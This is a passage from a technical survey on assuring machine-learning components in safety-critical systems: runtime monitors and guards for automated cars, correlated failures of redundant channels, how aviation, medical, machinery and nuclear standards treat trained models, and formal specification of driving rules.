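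Checks for unfamiliar input usually score each image by how unusual it is and reject those above a threshold. As with false detections, a small error rate per image adds up. Rejecting 1% of ordinary images would mean 720 false alarms an hour in the emergency brake example. Many of these checks are also trained models, so the team has to assure a second network.

In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues examine the same design for aircraft, where a simple monitor can be held to the strictest assurance level and the complex function to a lower one. They caution that range checks may not show whether a network's output is safe in its context. A more capable monitor could, but it would be more complex and harder to verify. They also discuss a backup that takes over only when the main function reports its own failure. Such a backup would not help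 if the main function missed a pedestrian without detecting its mistake.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The safe-distance check has an exact form. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for keeping an automated car from causing collisions. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

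d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and only then brakes, at b_min.

Suppose both cars drive at 70 km/h, or 19.4 m/s. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the minimum gap is

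9.7 + 0.3 + 52.2 − 23.6 ≈ 39 m,

or about two seconds of driving. If the rear car can also count on braking at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 12 metres.

A programmer can write this formula as ordinary code and verify it under Part 6, but someone has to choose the values. IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that such safety models must include, for example how hard the car ahead might brake, but it doesn't set the values. Cautious values protect against a wider range of driver behaviour, but if a car leaves 39 metres in dense traffic, another will often move into the gap, and the first car must then slow down to restore it.

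### A monitor tested in simulation

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor for confident but wrong outputs that trigger no error message. The monitor checked a pretrained pedestrian detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images while it remained there. They wrote the rule in a formal language for signals that change over time and generated the monitor's code from it. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

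The researchers ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs. In one of the failures it caught, the car turned into a low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive images. The monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking had vanished at close range.

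With only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. The false-alarm result is weaker still. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per run, which would mean about two false alarms an hour if a run lasted one minute. They also give no false-alarm figure for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector kept to the rule.

The monitor reads the detector's output, so it can detect that a pedestrian has disappeared, but not that the network never reported one. In the two failures the monitor missed, the network classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can supply the true identity of every object, but on the road the monitor would have to get it from another perception system.

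One suggestion is to pair a network that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor developed to ASIL B. Under ISO 26262's decomposition rules, the network would then have to reach ASIL B(D), so the team would again have to apply the standard's software process to a trained model. The network could stay at QM(D) only if the monitor reached ASIL D(D) and satisfied the original requirement alone. A monitor that depends on the network's output can't satisfy that requirement alone.

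### Guards with their own perception

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes guards that work without machine learning from guards that depend on it. A drone that must stay within a certain airspace can have a fully conventional guard, because ordinary navigation equipment measures its position. Designers can sometimes change the task to make a conventional guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

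A car in mixed traffic is harder to guard. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe, but it usually gets the positions of other road users from the car's trained perception system. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise RSS and similar proposals for this dependence. If the network misses a pedestrian, the guard has no data about her and will approve a manoeuvre that would hit her.

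One way to protect against a trained component's errors is to add a guard with its own simple sensors, such as a radar connected to a vehicle's brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such a guard covers only some dangers. They cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, many of which do not involve an obstacle ahead.

They also give the opposing argument that, in the last second before a crash, a car can do little except brake or swerve, so the guard may not need to know how the danger arose. The Tempe crash partly supports this view. A guard that brakes for any solid object would not have needed to classify the woman, which Uber's system failed to do consistently. But it would still have had to judge whether she was about to enter the car's path.

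Bloomfield and Rushby favour a design with several layers. A trained system drives the car, a second system with different trained perception watches for danger, and a conventional backup brakes as a last resort. Suppose the driving system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The backup, which detects only an obstruction, would brake hard. The second system could change lanes early enough to avoid the hard braking. The developer doesn't need strong evidence for the second system, because its purpose is to make interventions by the backup rare enough to tolerate.

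They also suggest using several conventional backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a camera with conventional image processing could look further ahead on a motorway and slow the car. The car would then need to recognise reliably which conditions it is in.

### Failures that two systems share

If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Much of the appeal of redundancy comes from this multiplication. *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012), a US government review of a draft, warned that fault tree analysis assumes failures are independent, which is "not always true".

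In the classic 1986 experiment on software, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities independently write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. They then ran a million random tests. The versions were reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 tests at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. In two of those tests, eight versions failed.

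Some inputs are simply harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had put this into a formula a year earlier. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, and p its average over all inputs. Two independently written versions then both fail with probability

p² + Var(θ),

where the variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. Suppose a detector never misses a pedestrian in 90% of approaches but misses half of them in the other 10%, when the light is poor. Its average miss rate is 5%. Two such detectors would both miss 0.25% of pedestrians if their failures were independent. In fact, they both miss half of a half of 10%, which is 2.5%.

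Neural networks can also fail together because developers often train them on the same images or start from the same pretrained model. Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared image classifiers in 2021 and found that the more two networks' training methods differed, the less their errors overlapped. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Neither study measured pedestrian detectors in traffic, so a car maker could not use their figures in a fault tree.

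Separate inputs don't guarantee independence. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) compares a network with separate branches for camera and lidar to redundant subsystems under ISO 26262. If one sensor fails, the other branch still supplies information. But both branches feed a shared part of the network, and in the version the paper describes, software merges the lidar data with the camera image before a single network processes the result. A fault in that network would affect the processing of both inputs. The paper presents a concept without measurements and leaves the proof of independence to future work.

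A second channel can still be worth adding. In the example with poor light, the second detector halves the miss rate even though the failures are strongly linked. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that the result can be much better if the two versions are developed by different methods, because the benefit then depends on whether the same inputs are hard for both. A low sun blinds a camera but not a radar, so radar would complement the detector better than a second camera network would.

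Bloomfield and Rushby agree that combinations of different perception systems are generally more reliable than single ones. But they argue that, while developers can find evidence for a modest degree of independence, no feasible amount of testing can establish enough to justify multiplying two small failure rates. A team could therefore claim in its safety case that the second channel catches, say, half of the first channel's misses, if tests in difficult conditions support that figure, without multiplying the two channels' failure rates.

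### Unsafe stops and false alarms

Even if a monitor catches every error, the system still needs a safe action to take next. Without a driver to take over, a car usually has to stop, and a stopped car can be dangerous in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

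In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but to do so safely, the car had to detect whether anyone was underneath.

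A monitor can instead hand control to a simpler driving system that brings the car to a suitable place to stop. This avoids stopping in the lane, but the simpler system needs reliable perception to find a clear path when the main perception system may have failed. Restricting where the car operates can make the simpler system's task easier. For example, finding a place to stop is much easier on a road with a continuous hard shoulder than on a city street.

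False alarms add to the number of stops. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops each driverless car once every 1,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would then make 10 unnecessary stops in traffic every day. Some of these could cause rear-end collisions, which the team has to count against the collisions the monitor prevents. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the stops, but the monitor would also miss more of the network's real errors.

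## Adapted standards in aviation, medicine, machinery and nuclear power

Aviation, medicine, machinery and nuclear power also have safety standards that predate machine learning, and trained models fit these no better than they fit ISO 26262. Medicine has still progressed further than aviation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, whereas *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

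### Tracing and coverage in aircraft software

Aviation authorities approve commercial aircraft software mainly under DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA developed with its European counterpart EUROCAE. The developer first works out what could happen if a function failed. The worst effect determines the software level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Structural coverage |
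|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft (catastrophic) | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injury to a few people (hazardous) | 69 | Decision |
| C | Possible injuries or a much higher crew workload (major) | 62 | Statement |
| D | Inconvenience or a slightly higher workload (minor) | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Under the rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a major one no more than about once in 100,000. These rates apply to complete systems. Like ISO 26262, DO-178C sets no failure rate for software and relies on a rigorous process.

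DO-178C requires developers to trace each system requirement to high-level software requirements, then to low-level ones and finally to source code, and to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If no test reached a branch, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the branch may do something nobody asked for. For example, a program might have to warn pilots who descend below 500 feet with the landing gear up, but a programmer has left in a branch that silences the warning. Tests written from the requirements won't reach that branch, so the coverage analysis will show that it was never run.

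A network that finds runways in camera images could mistake a straight motorway for a runway, but no branch in the code corresponds to that error. As with the pedestrian detector, a single image runs almost all the code, so full coverage doesn't show whether the network makes the error.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International is writing the aviation standard for machine learning. In its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee says the gap is in the low-level design, which a machine develops and nobody can trace directly to a functional need. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation report on neural networks that makes a similar point: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

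*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also argues that a neural network breaks DO-178C's assumption that the same input always produces the same output. This claim is too strong for the networks aviation is considering. Once its weights are fixed after training, a network can give the same output for the same image every time, so testers can repeat their tests. Testing is still difficult because a correct output for one image doesn't guarantee a correct output for another.

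### EASA's learning assurance

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) concedes that requirements passed down from system to component may not fully describe behaviour learned from data. Its substitute, "learning assurance", requires the developer to supply evidence about the data, the training and the model's performance throughout its declared operating conditions.

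EASA extends the V-model to a W. In the first V, the developer specifies, trains and verifies the machine-learning model. In the second, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the developer implements it on the target hardware and verifies it again. The second verification can catch conversion errors, for instance after engineers round the weights of a runway detector from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers to fit it on a small processor.

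According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's objectives include tests against a formal specification, evidence of stable behaviour in rare conditions, and a numerical bound on how well the model generalises. A simple bound of this kind is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

which holds with probability 1 − δ for n independent test images that the developer did not use in training or in choosing the model. If the runway detector gets 1% of 10,000 test images wrong, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 2.2%. To shrink the margin to one in 100,000, the developer would need 15 billion images. Sharper methods need fewer, and 300,000 images without a single error would support a claim of one in 100,000. All these figures again depend on representative test images, which is why EASA puts so much weight on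 the data.

In some cases, mathematical proof can replace sampling. Researchers used the program Reluplex to check ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. One property specified how the network must rate doing nothing when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Engineers could state this property exactly for every value in a range because the inputs are quantities such as distance, speed and angle, whereas nobody can write a comparable statement about which patterns of pixels are runways.

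Luettig and colleagues tried out EASA's guidance on ADIMA, a system that identifies the device connected to an aircraft computer from its electrical behaviour. They used LED lamps as the test devices. One network checks whether the measured curve resembles the training data, and a second classifies the lamp. Getting a lamp's colour wrong has no safety effect, but failing to notice a broken emergency light is a major failure. Treating some other device as a lamp could start a fire, which the researchers rate as catastrophic.

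The researchers followed EASA's process and met key objectives, but many other objectives did not apply because they concern how people work with AI. ADIMA is also an easy case because a laboratory can measure how each lamp behaves.

Luettig and colleagues also applied the Overarching Properties, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supports as a flexible way to justify new methods. A developer must argue that the defined behaviour is what people want (intent), that the system behaves as defined (correctness) and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Innocuity covers what DO-178C's coverage analysis looks for in ordinary code. It remains hard to show for a neural network because nobody can identify which weights are extra. Applying the properties revealed several reasons why the safety argument for ADIMA might be wrong.

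### Proposed rules and a delayed standard

EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents them as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which do not apply to aircraft directly. The proposal is a general framework, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build it into the rules for each area of aviation. Until the EU adopts such rules, developers have guidance and drafts to work from.

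EASA grades AI by its role: level 1 assists people, level 2 acts under their oversight, and level 3 works with little or no human intervention. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends its guidance to level 3 and reinforcement learning, with comments open until 12 August. A higher level does not necessarily mean greater danger, since a level 1 assistant that gives pilots a wrong altitude could do far more harm than a level 3 system that controls the cabin lights.

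The joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is narrower. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any model whose failure would require a level above C. A runway detector that advises the pilot might qualify, but not one that lands the aircraft alone. The committee says the limit protects against the uncertainty of a new technology. The standard would still allow the monitored design that Fenn and colleagues examined, with the monitor at level A and the trained function at level C. They also warned that engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine a trained component's failure rate, so nobody can show that it meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

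The committee was formed in 2019. Its first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. Developers expect authorities to recognise it as a means of complying with the future rules. A gap analysis for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

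### Medical software and risk management

IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, sorts software into three safety classes, of which C is the strictest. Software belongs in class C if its failure could contribute to death or serious injury, in B if the injury would be less serious, and in A if failure could not cause injury or would not pose an unacceptable risk. The developer must assume that the software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is. Safeguards outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on a pump, can lower the class.

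IEC 62304 requires written requirements and system tests for all classes. Class B adds an architecture and checks on individual software units, and class C adds a detailed design from which a programmer could write each unit correctly. A trained model cannot meet the class C design requirement as written, because its developer can document the layers of a network but no programmer could work out the weights from a document. IEC 62304 still conflicts with trained models less than DO-178C does, because it does not prescribe structural coverage.

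IEC 62304 treats bought-in software without adequate development records, which can include a pretrained network, as "software of unknown provenance". The manufacturer must specify what it needs from such software and review any published list of known faults. For an ordinary program library, that list might include a crash on empty files. A list for a pretrained network would have to describe the kinds of image it gets wrong, and its supplier may know few of them.

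ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, fits trained models better because it doesn't depend on how the software works. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, reduces the risk and collects information after release. The likelihood can be split into two parts:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂,

where P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P₂ the probability that it then leads to harm. As in ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

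### When a wrong diagnosis does the harm

If the software in an infusion pump fails, the pump may inject too much of a drug within minutes. Engineers can look for the fault, correct it and show that the pump now delivers the right dose. A tumour detector can harm a patient even when its software runs as built. The harm may appear months later, and it depends on what the doctor does with the result.

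Unlike a pump, a cancer detector has no output that is always safe. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 have cancer. The detector finds 90% of the cancers and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people, so it misses 5 cancers and flags about 498 people who don't have the disease. Only 8% of the people it flags have cancer. If the manufacturer lowers the threshold so that the detector finds 48 of the 50 cancers, it might wrongly flag 10% of the healthy people, or 995. Three more patients would get early treatment, but about 500 more people would face needless worry and further tests, some of which carry risks.

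The doctor's role affects the risk as much as the error rate does. If a radiologist examines every scan independently and finds three of the five cancers the detector missed, two remain undetected. If she looks only at the scans the detector flags, all five remain undetected. In practice, she may see the detector's result first and search less carefully when it reports nothing. To estimate P₂, the manufacturer therefore needs evidence about how doctors use the device as well as about the software. A car maker similarly needs evidence for its controllability rating.

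The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) grades medical software by how ill the patient is and by whether the software determines the diagnosis or only informs it. EU law puts diagnostic software in its highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

Averages can also hide a higher risk to a minority of patients. A detector that finds 92% of cancers in nine-tenths of patients and 72% in the rest still finds 90% overall. A faulty batch of pumps might harm any patient given one of the pumps, but a detector trained on too few images of dense breast tissue would repeatedly miss cancers in the same group of women.

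BS/AAMI 34971, a joint British and American document from 2023, follows the steps of ISO 14971 and adds guidance on hazards typical of machine learning, such as biased data, overfitting and excessive trust in the output. The IMDRF's ten principles of good machine learning practice, issued in 2025, call for representative data, independent test sets and attention to how well the doctor and the model perform together. Neither sets a required accuracy or replaces IEC 62304.

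Medicine could adopt trained models early partly because doctors were already used to tests with known error rates. A regulator can judge a tumour detector as it would a blood test, by testing it on patients whose diagnosis is known from other methods, without tracing its answers to individual weights. But such a study is weak evidence of how the detector will perform in a hospital with a different scanner or different patients.

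### IEC 61508 and artificial intelligence

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). For a safety function that operates continuously, the rate of dangerous failures caused by hardware must be below 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 and below 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4. For software, the standard again provides tables of recommended techniques.

One of these tables, in the 2010 edition, marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation at SIL 1. The entry covers only systems that use AI to correct their own faults, though some engineers read it as a general ban. Even for those systems, a developer could depart from the recommendation by justifying the choice to the assessor. A person-detecting camera conflicts with other parts of the standard, above all the assumption, shared with ISO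 26262, that developers start from a written specification.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Its committee proposes to sort applications in two ways. The first is by technology class:

- Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards.
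- Class II covers AI that those standards do not fully fit, but for which additional methods can provide the necessary safety properties.
- Class III covers AI for which nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

The class depends on how well engineers understand the model. A formula fitted to data on how a motor's temperature rises with its current could belong in class I, because the relationship follows known physics and engineers can check the formula against a complete description. A network that recognises people belongs in class II at best. Assessors choose between classes II and III by judging whether the available methods are good enough, and two assessors could disagree.

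The second way is by usage level, which depends on what the AI can affect. The levels could apply to a factory robot as follows:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automatic decisions | A network stops the robot when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network reports wear in the stopping circuit to a technician |
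| B1 | Used only in development, with automatic decisions | A tool writes code for the stopping function |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool suggests tests, and an engineer chooses among them |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network plans the robot's path and may bring it close to people more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and reliably separated from it | A network sorts finished parts in another area |

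At level D, the AI needs no special safety requirements, whatever its class. A class III network at level A1 has no accepted route to approval. For class II, the developer considers three stages: collecting the data, learning from them and producing outputs in operation. At each stage, the developer chooses the properties the system needs, the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the result.

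Machine builders can often give the AI a less safety-critical role. IEC 61508 gives priority to making the design inherently safe, then to adding protective devices, and only then to relying on warnings. A light curtain, which stops the robot when someone breaks a beam, can protect people whatever path a neural network plans for the robot. Machinery standards usually assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for reaching through the beams. A camera system whose neural network needs another 0.3 seconds to recognise a person would add about half a metre. The curtain is simpler to justify, but the camera may be the only choice if people and robots have to share a workspace.

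TR 5469 is a technical report, so a developer cannot claim conformity with it. ISO and IEC are preparing a follow-up series, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* explains that AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing the series together. According to the catalogue entry for Part 3 (examples) of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A draft at that stage normally needs another vote before publication. The status of Parts 1 and 2 is less clear, but Part 2 was still a new proposal in mid-2025, so a machine builder should treat the whole series as unfinished.

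### Nuclear power and the two-part safety case

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) mostly sets goals and leaves the operator of a nuclear site to show how it meets them. For a computer-based safety system, the operator's argument that it meets them has two parts. "Production excellence" means showing that the developer worked to a high standard throughout, for example by following IEC 60880 for the most important software. "Independent confidence building measures" are separate checks of whether the finished system is fit for purpose.

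Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report that gives ONR expert advice but is not ONR policy, concludes that trained models cause problems for both parts. Good practice in AI development changes quickly, so it is hard to say which standard a developer should have followed. Compliance would also be weaker evidence than usual, because reviewers cannot compare the weights with the design intent at each stage. The independent checks then consist mostly of testing the model from outside. Static analysis can still show that the program running the network will not crash, but not that the network's answers are right.

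Adelard also argues that if engineers could specify the right output for every input, they could probably write the function without AI. This is true of recognising people but not of every task. For ACAS Xu, for example, engineers already had a table of ratings, and they trained networks to reproduce it because the table took up too much memory.

A network's errors are systematic in principle, but nobody can describe in advance all the inputs that cause them, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat them as random. The operator then has to use the same statistics as a car maker counting failure-free hours. If a reactor's shutdown system may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 representative demands without a failure, and the count starts again whenever the developer retrains the network.

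Representative tests are especially hard to obtain for a reactor shutdown system. Adelard warns that models behave unexpectedly on inputs that are rare in their training data, such as readings taken when other equipment has failed. A shutdown system has to work in those circumstances. Reactors run normally almost all the time, so their records contain very few real emergencies, and the developer would have to rely on simulated ones.

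Adelard therefore recommends assessing the whole system around the AI, including its operators and monitors, and asking how well the plant can tolerate a wrong answer. This favours uses where someone can check the output before acting on it, such as planning maintenance. Designers can also bias a system towards the safer kind of error. A face recognition system at a gate could refuse entry when a match is uncertain, although that would be the wrong choice for a door that people need in a fire.

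A human supervisor is not enough if she can't tell when the AI is wrong or has no time to intervene. Adelard is even more sceptical about models that keep learning in operation, because the operator would have to show that every possible change is safe. It considers this infeasible in most cases, so it generally assumes that training ends before use.

### Hazards and approval systems

A machine can usually stop when its safety system detects a problem, which gives its builder a simple fallback. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a single failure can kill hundreds of people, so the aviation committee excludes trained models from the most critical functions. A reactor can shut down, but the system that shuts it down must work in conditions that almost never occur. In medicine, the alternative to an imperfect tumour detector is often a doctor who also misses tumours, so withholding a useful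 device can harm patients.

Approval systems add to these differences. Aviation authorities approve a design before it flies and need agreed methods for judging it, so the missing standard delays all applicants. Nuclear operators can make their own case, but each must persuade the regulator without a settled precedent. Medical regulators already accept clinical studies as evidence of performance, while the FDA's rule on ISO 13485 covers the manufacturer's quality system. Many machine builders assess their own products, so they depend heavily on published standards to judge whether they have done enough.

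| Domain | Integrity scale, lowest to highest | Main evidence | Learning after release | Legal status of the AI supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ASIL A to D | Work products and an assurance argument | The developer must approve each modified version before release | ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary |
| Aviation | Software levels E to A | Traced requirements, tests and coverage; for trained models, also evidence on data and generalisation | The ED-324 draft excludes it | ED-324 is a draft and NPA 2025-07 a proposal |
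| Medicine | Software classes A to C | Risk management records, software documents and clinical evidence | The FDA can authorise a plan for specific changes in advance | BS/AAMI 34971 and the IMDRF principles are voluntary guidance |
| Machinery and process industry | SIL 1 to 4 | Hardware failure rates, software techniques and a safety assessment | ISO/IEC warn that it undermines earlier verification | TR 5469 is informative and TS 22440 a draft |
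| Nuclear power (UK) | Safety categories C to A | Production excellence and independent checks | Adelard considers it infeasible to assure in most cases | Adelard's report is advice to ONR and binds nobody |

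## Making clauses checkable and keeping the specification current

In all these industries, a developer has to turn each sentence of a standard or regulation into something that a person or a program can check. This works better for rules about behaviour than for duties about process. The resulting specification can go out of date when the model, its surroundings or the standard changes.

### From clause to evidence

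Rule 171 of the Highway Code, the official guide to driving in Britain, requires drivers to stop at the line at a stop sign. It then says: "Wait for a safe gap in the traffic before you move off." *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates this and other junction rules into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can execute. After stopping, the car queries the program for permission to enter the junction, but the program can't return an answer until someone has defined a safe gap.

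Suppose the car needs 4 seconds to cross, and the team adds a margin of 2 seconds. The team can then write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time:

G(enter → Aᵢ ≥ 6 s for every vehicle i).

G means "at every moment". "Enter" is true at the moment the car crosses the stop line, and Aᵢ is the time vehicle i would need to reach the junction at its current speed. A program can check this formula against a driving trace, which records where everything was at each moment. If a lorry travelling at 50 km/h is 70 metres away when the car enters, it will arrive in 5 seconds, so the car breaks the rule by 1 second. If the lorry is 90 metres away, the car obeys the rule with about half a second to spare.

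A process duty follows the same steps but ends in a different kind of check. ISO 26262, for example, requires a hazard analysis and an independent review of it:

| Step | Behavioural rule | Process duty |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Wait for a safe gap before moving off | Analyse the hazards and have someone independent review the analysis |
| Interpretation | No vehicle may arrive until 2 seconds after the car has crossed | The reviewer must not report to the project's manager |
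| Requirement | The formula above | A signed review of the current version shall exist before release |
| Test | Run the formula on simulated and recorded crossings | Check the version, the reviewer's name and the date |
| Evidence | The traces, with a verdict and margin for each | The hazard analysis and the review report |

A program could run both tests, but the second only shows that the work product exists and that someone reviewed it. In the experiment with the driverless pod, some groups rated a collision ASIL C and another rated it QM, and either rating could have passed this check. Another engineer has to read the analysis to find a mistake in it.

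The first test depends on an accurate trace. If the car records the trace itself, the trace will omit any lorry that the car's detector misses, and the formula will still hold. The team therefore needs a simulator or a separate measurement, such as a camera above the junction. The formula also assumes that the lorry keeps its speed, so a lorry that accelerates will arrive sooner than predicted.

Other researchers have formalised existing texts in similar ways. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a formula for the "large enough" following distance that German traffic law requires, and *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) formalises dangerous situations from an ISO standard on testing automated driving.

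### Small changes in a definition

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalises 19 driving rules and scores how badly a car violates each one. In tests on 92 traffic situations where people had compared pairs of possible trajectories, the ranked rules favoured the same trajectory as the people in about 81% of comparisons. Individual people typically agreed with the combined human preference only about 84% of the time, so the rules could hardly have done much better.

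The researchers then changed some definitions. Originally, the whole car had to be on the correct side of the road. When they required only its centre to be there, agreement fell by 2 percentage points and the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons. Changing how the program decides which vehicles are ahead or to the side altered only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule decided the result in 251 comparisons. An engineer using the results to find out what the car did wrong could therefore reach a different diagnosis even where the preferred trajectory stayed the same.

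Two teams can also give the same name to different rules. Chang and colleagues count a collision with a pedestrian only if the two shapes overlap, and use a separate rule for passing too close. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) counts a violation of its pedestrian collision rule when the car comes within 0.625 metres of a pedestrian. A car that passes at 0.6 metres would therefore break this rule but not Chang and colleagues' collision rule. An assessor who receives a compliance percentage also needs the rule definitions.

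### Ranking rules that conflict

A car that waits at the junction forever satisfies the safe-gap formula. The team could prevent this by adding a rule that the car must enter the junction within two minutes. But in dense traffic there might be no six-second gap in that time, and the car would then have to break one of the rules.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car developer nuTonomy, proposed handling such conflicts with a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns a number to every possible outcome. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. A speed limit rule could measure how long the car exceeds the limit, and a collision rule could measure the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies. If a collision is unavoidable, the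 collision rule still favours braking, whereas a simple ban on collisions would treat all the remaining options as equally bad.

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less than y does. Suppose a car can either hit an obstacle or cross a double line. Crossing the line is better if the rule against collisions has priority over the rule against crossing the line.

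The priority order can be incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, an obstacle blocks part of the lane, and the car can stop, squeeze past, or leave the lane to keep its distance. Stopping is the worst option if the rule against getting stuck has priority over both lane keeping and clearance. But if nobody has ranked lane keeping against clearance, the developer can choose between squeezing past and leaving the lane. A national authority could settle this by adding a priority between the two rules. Censi and colleagues prove that such an addition never reverses a strict preference that already follows from the rulebook. An international standard could therefore supply a basic rulebook for countries to refine.

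Chang and colleagues summarise violations in a single number by giving each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. Four strictly ranked rules have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the first counts for more than breaking the other three together.

Strict priority can have absurd results. If clearance always comes before lane keeping, the car should leave its lane to gain one centimetre of clearance. Designers can avoid this by counting a violation only below a certain clearance, say 1 metre. Fault is harder to handle. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. In their example, the car hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. But a car that followed this ranking literally would also accept a fatal crash caused by someone else to avoid a scratch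 that would be its own fault. Censi and colleagues would ideally leave such priorities to national regulation based on public debate.

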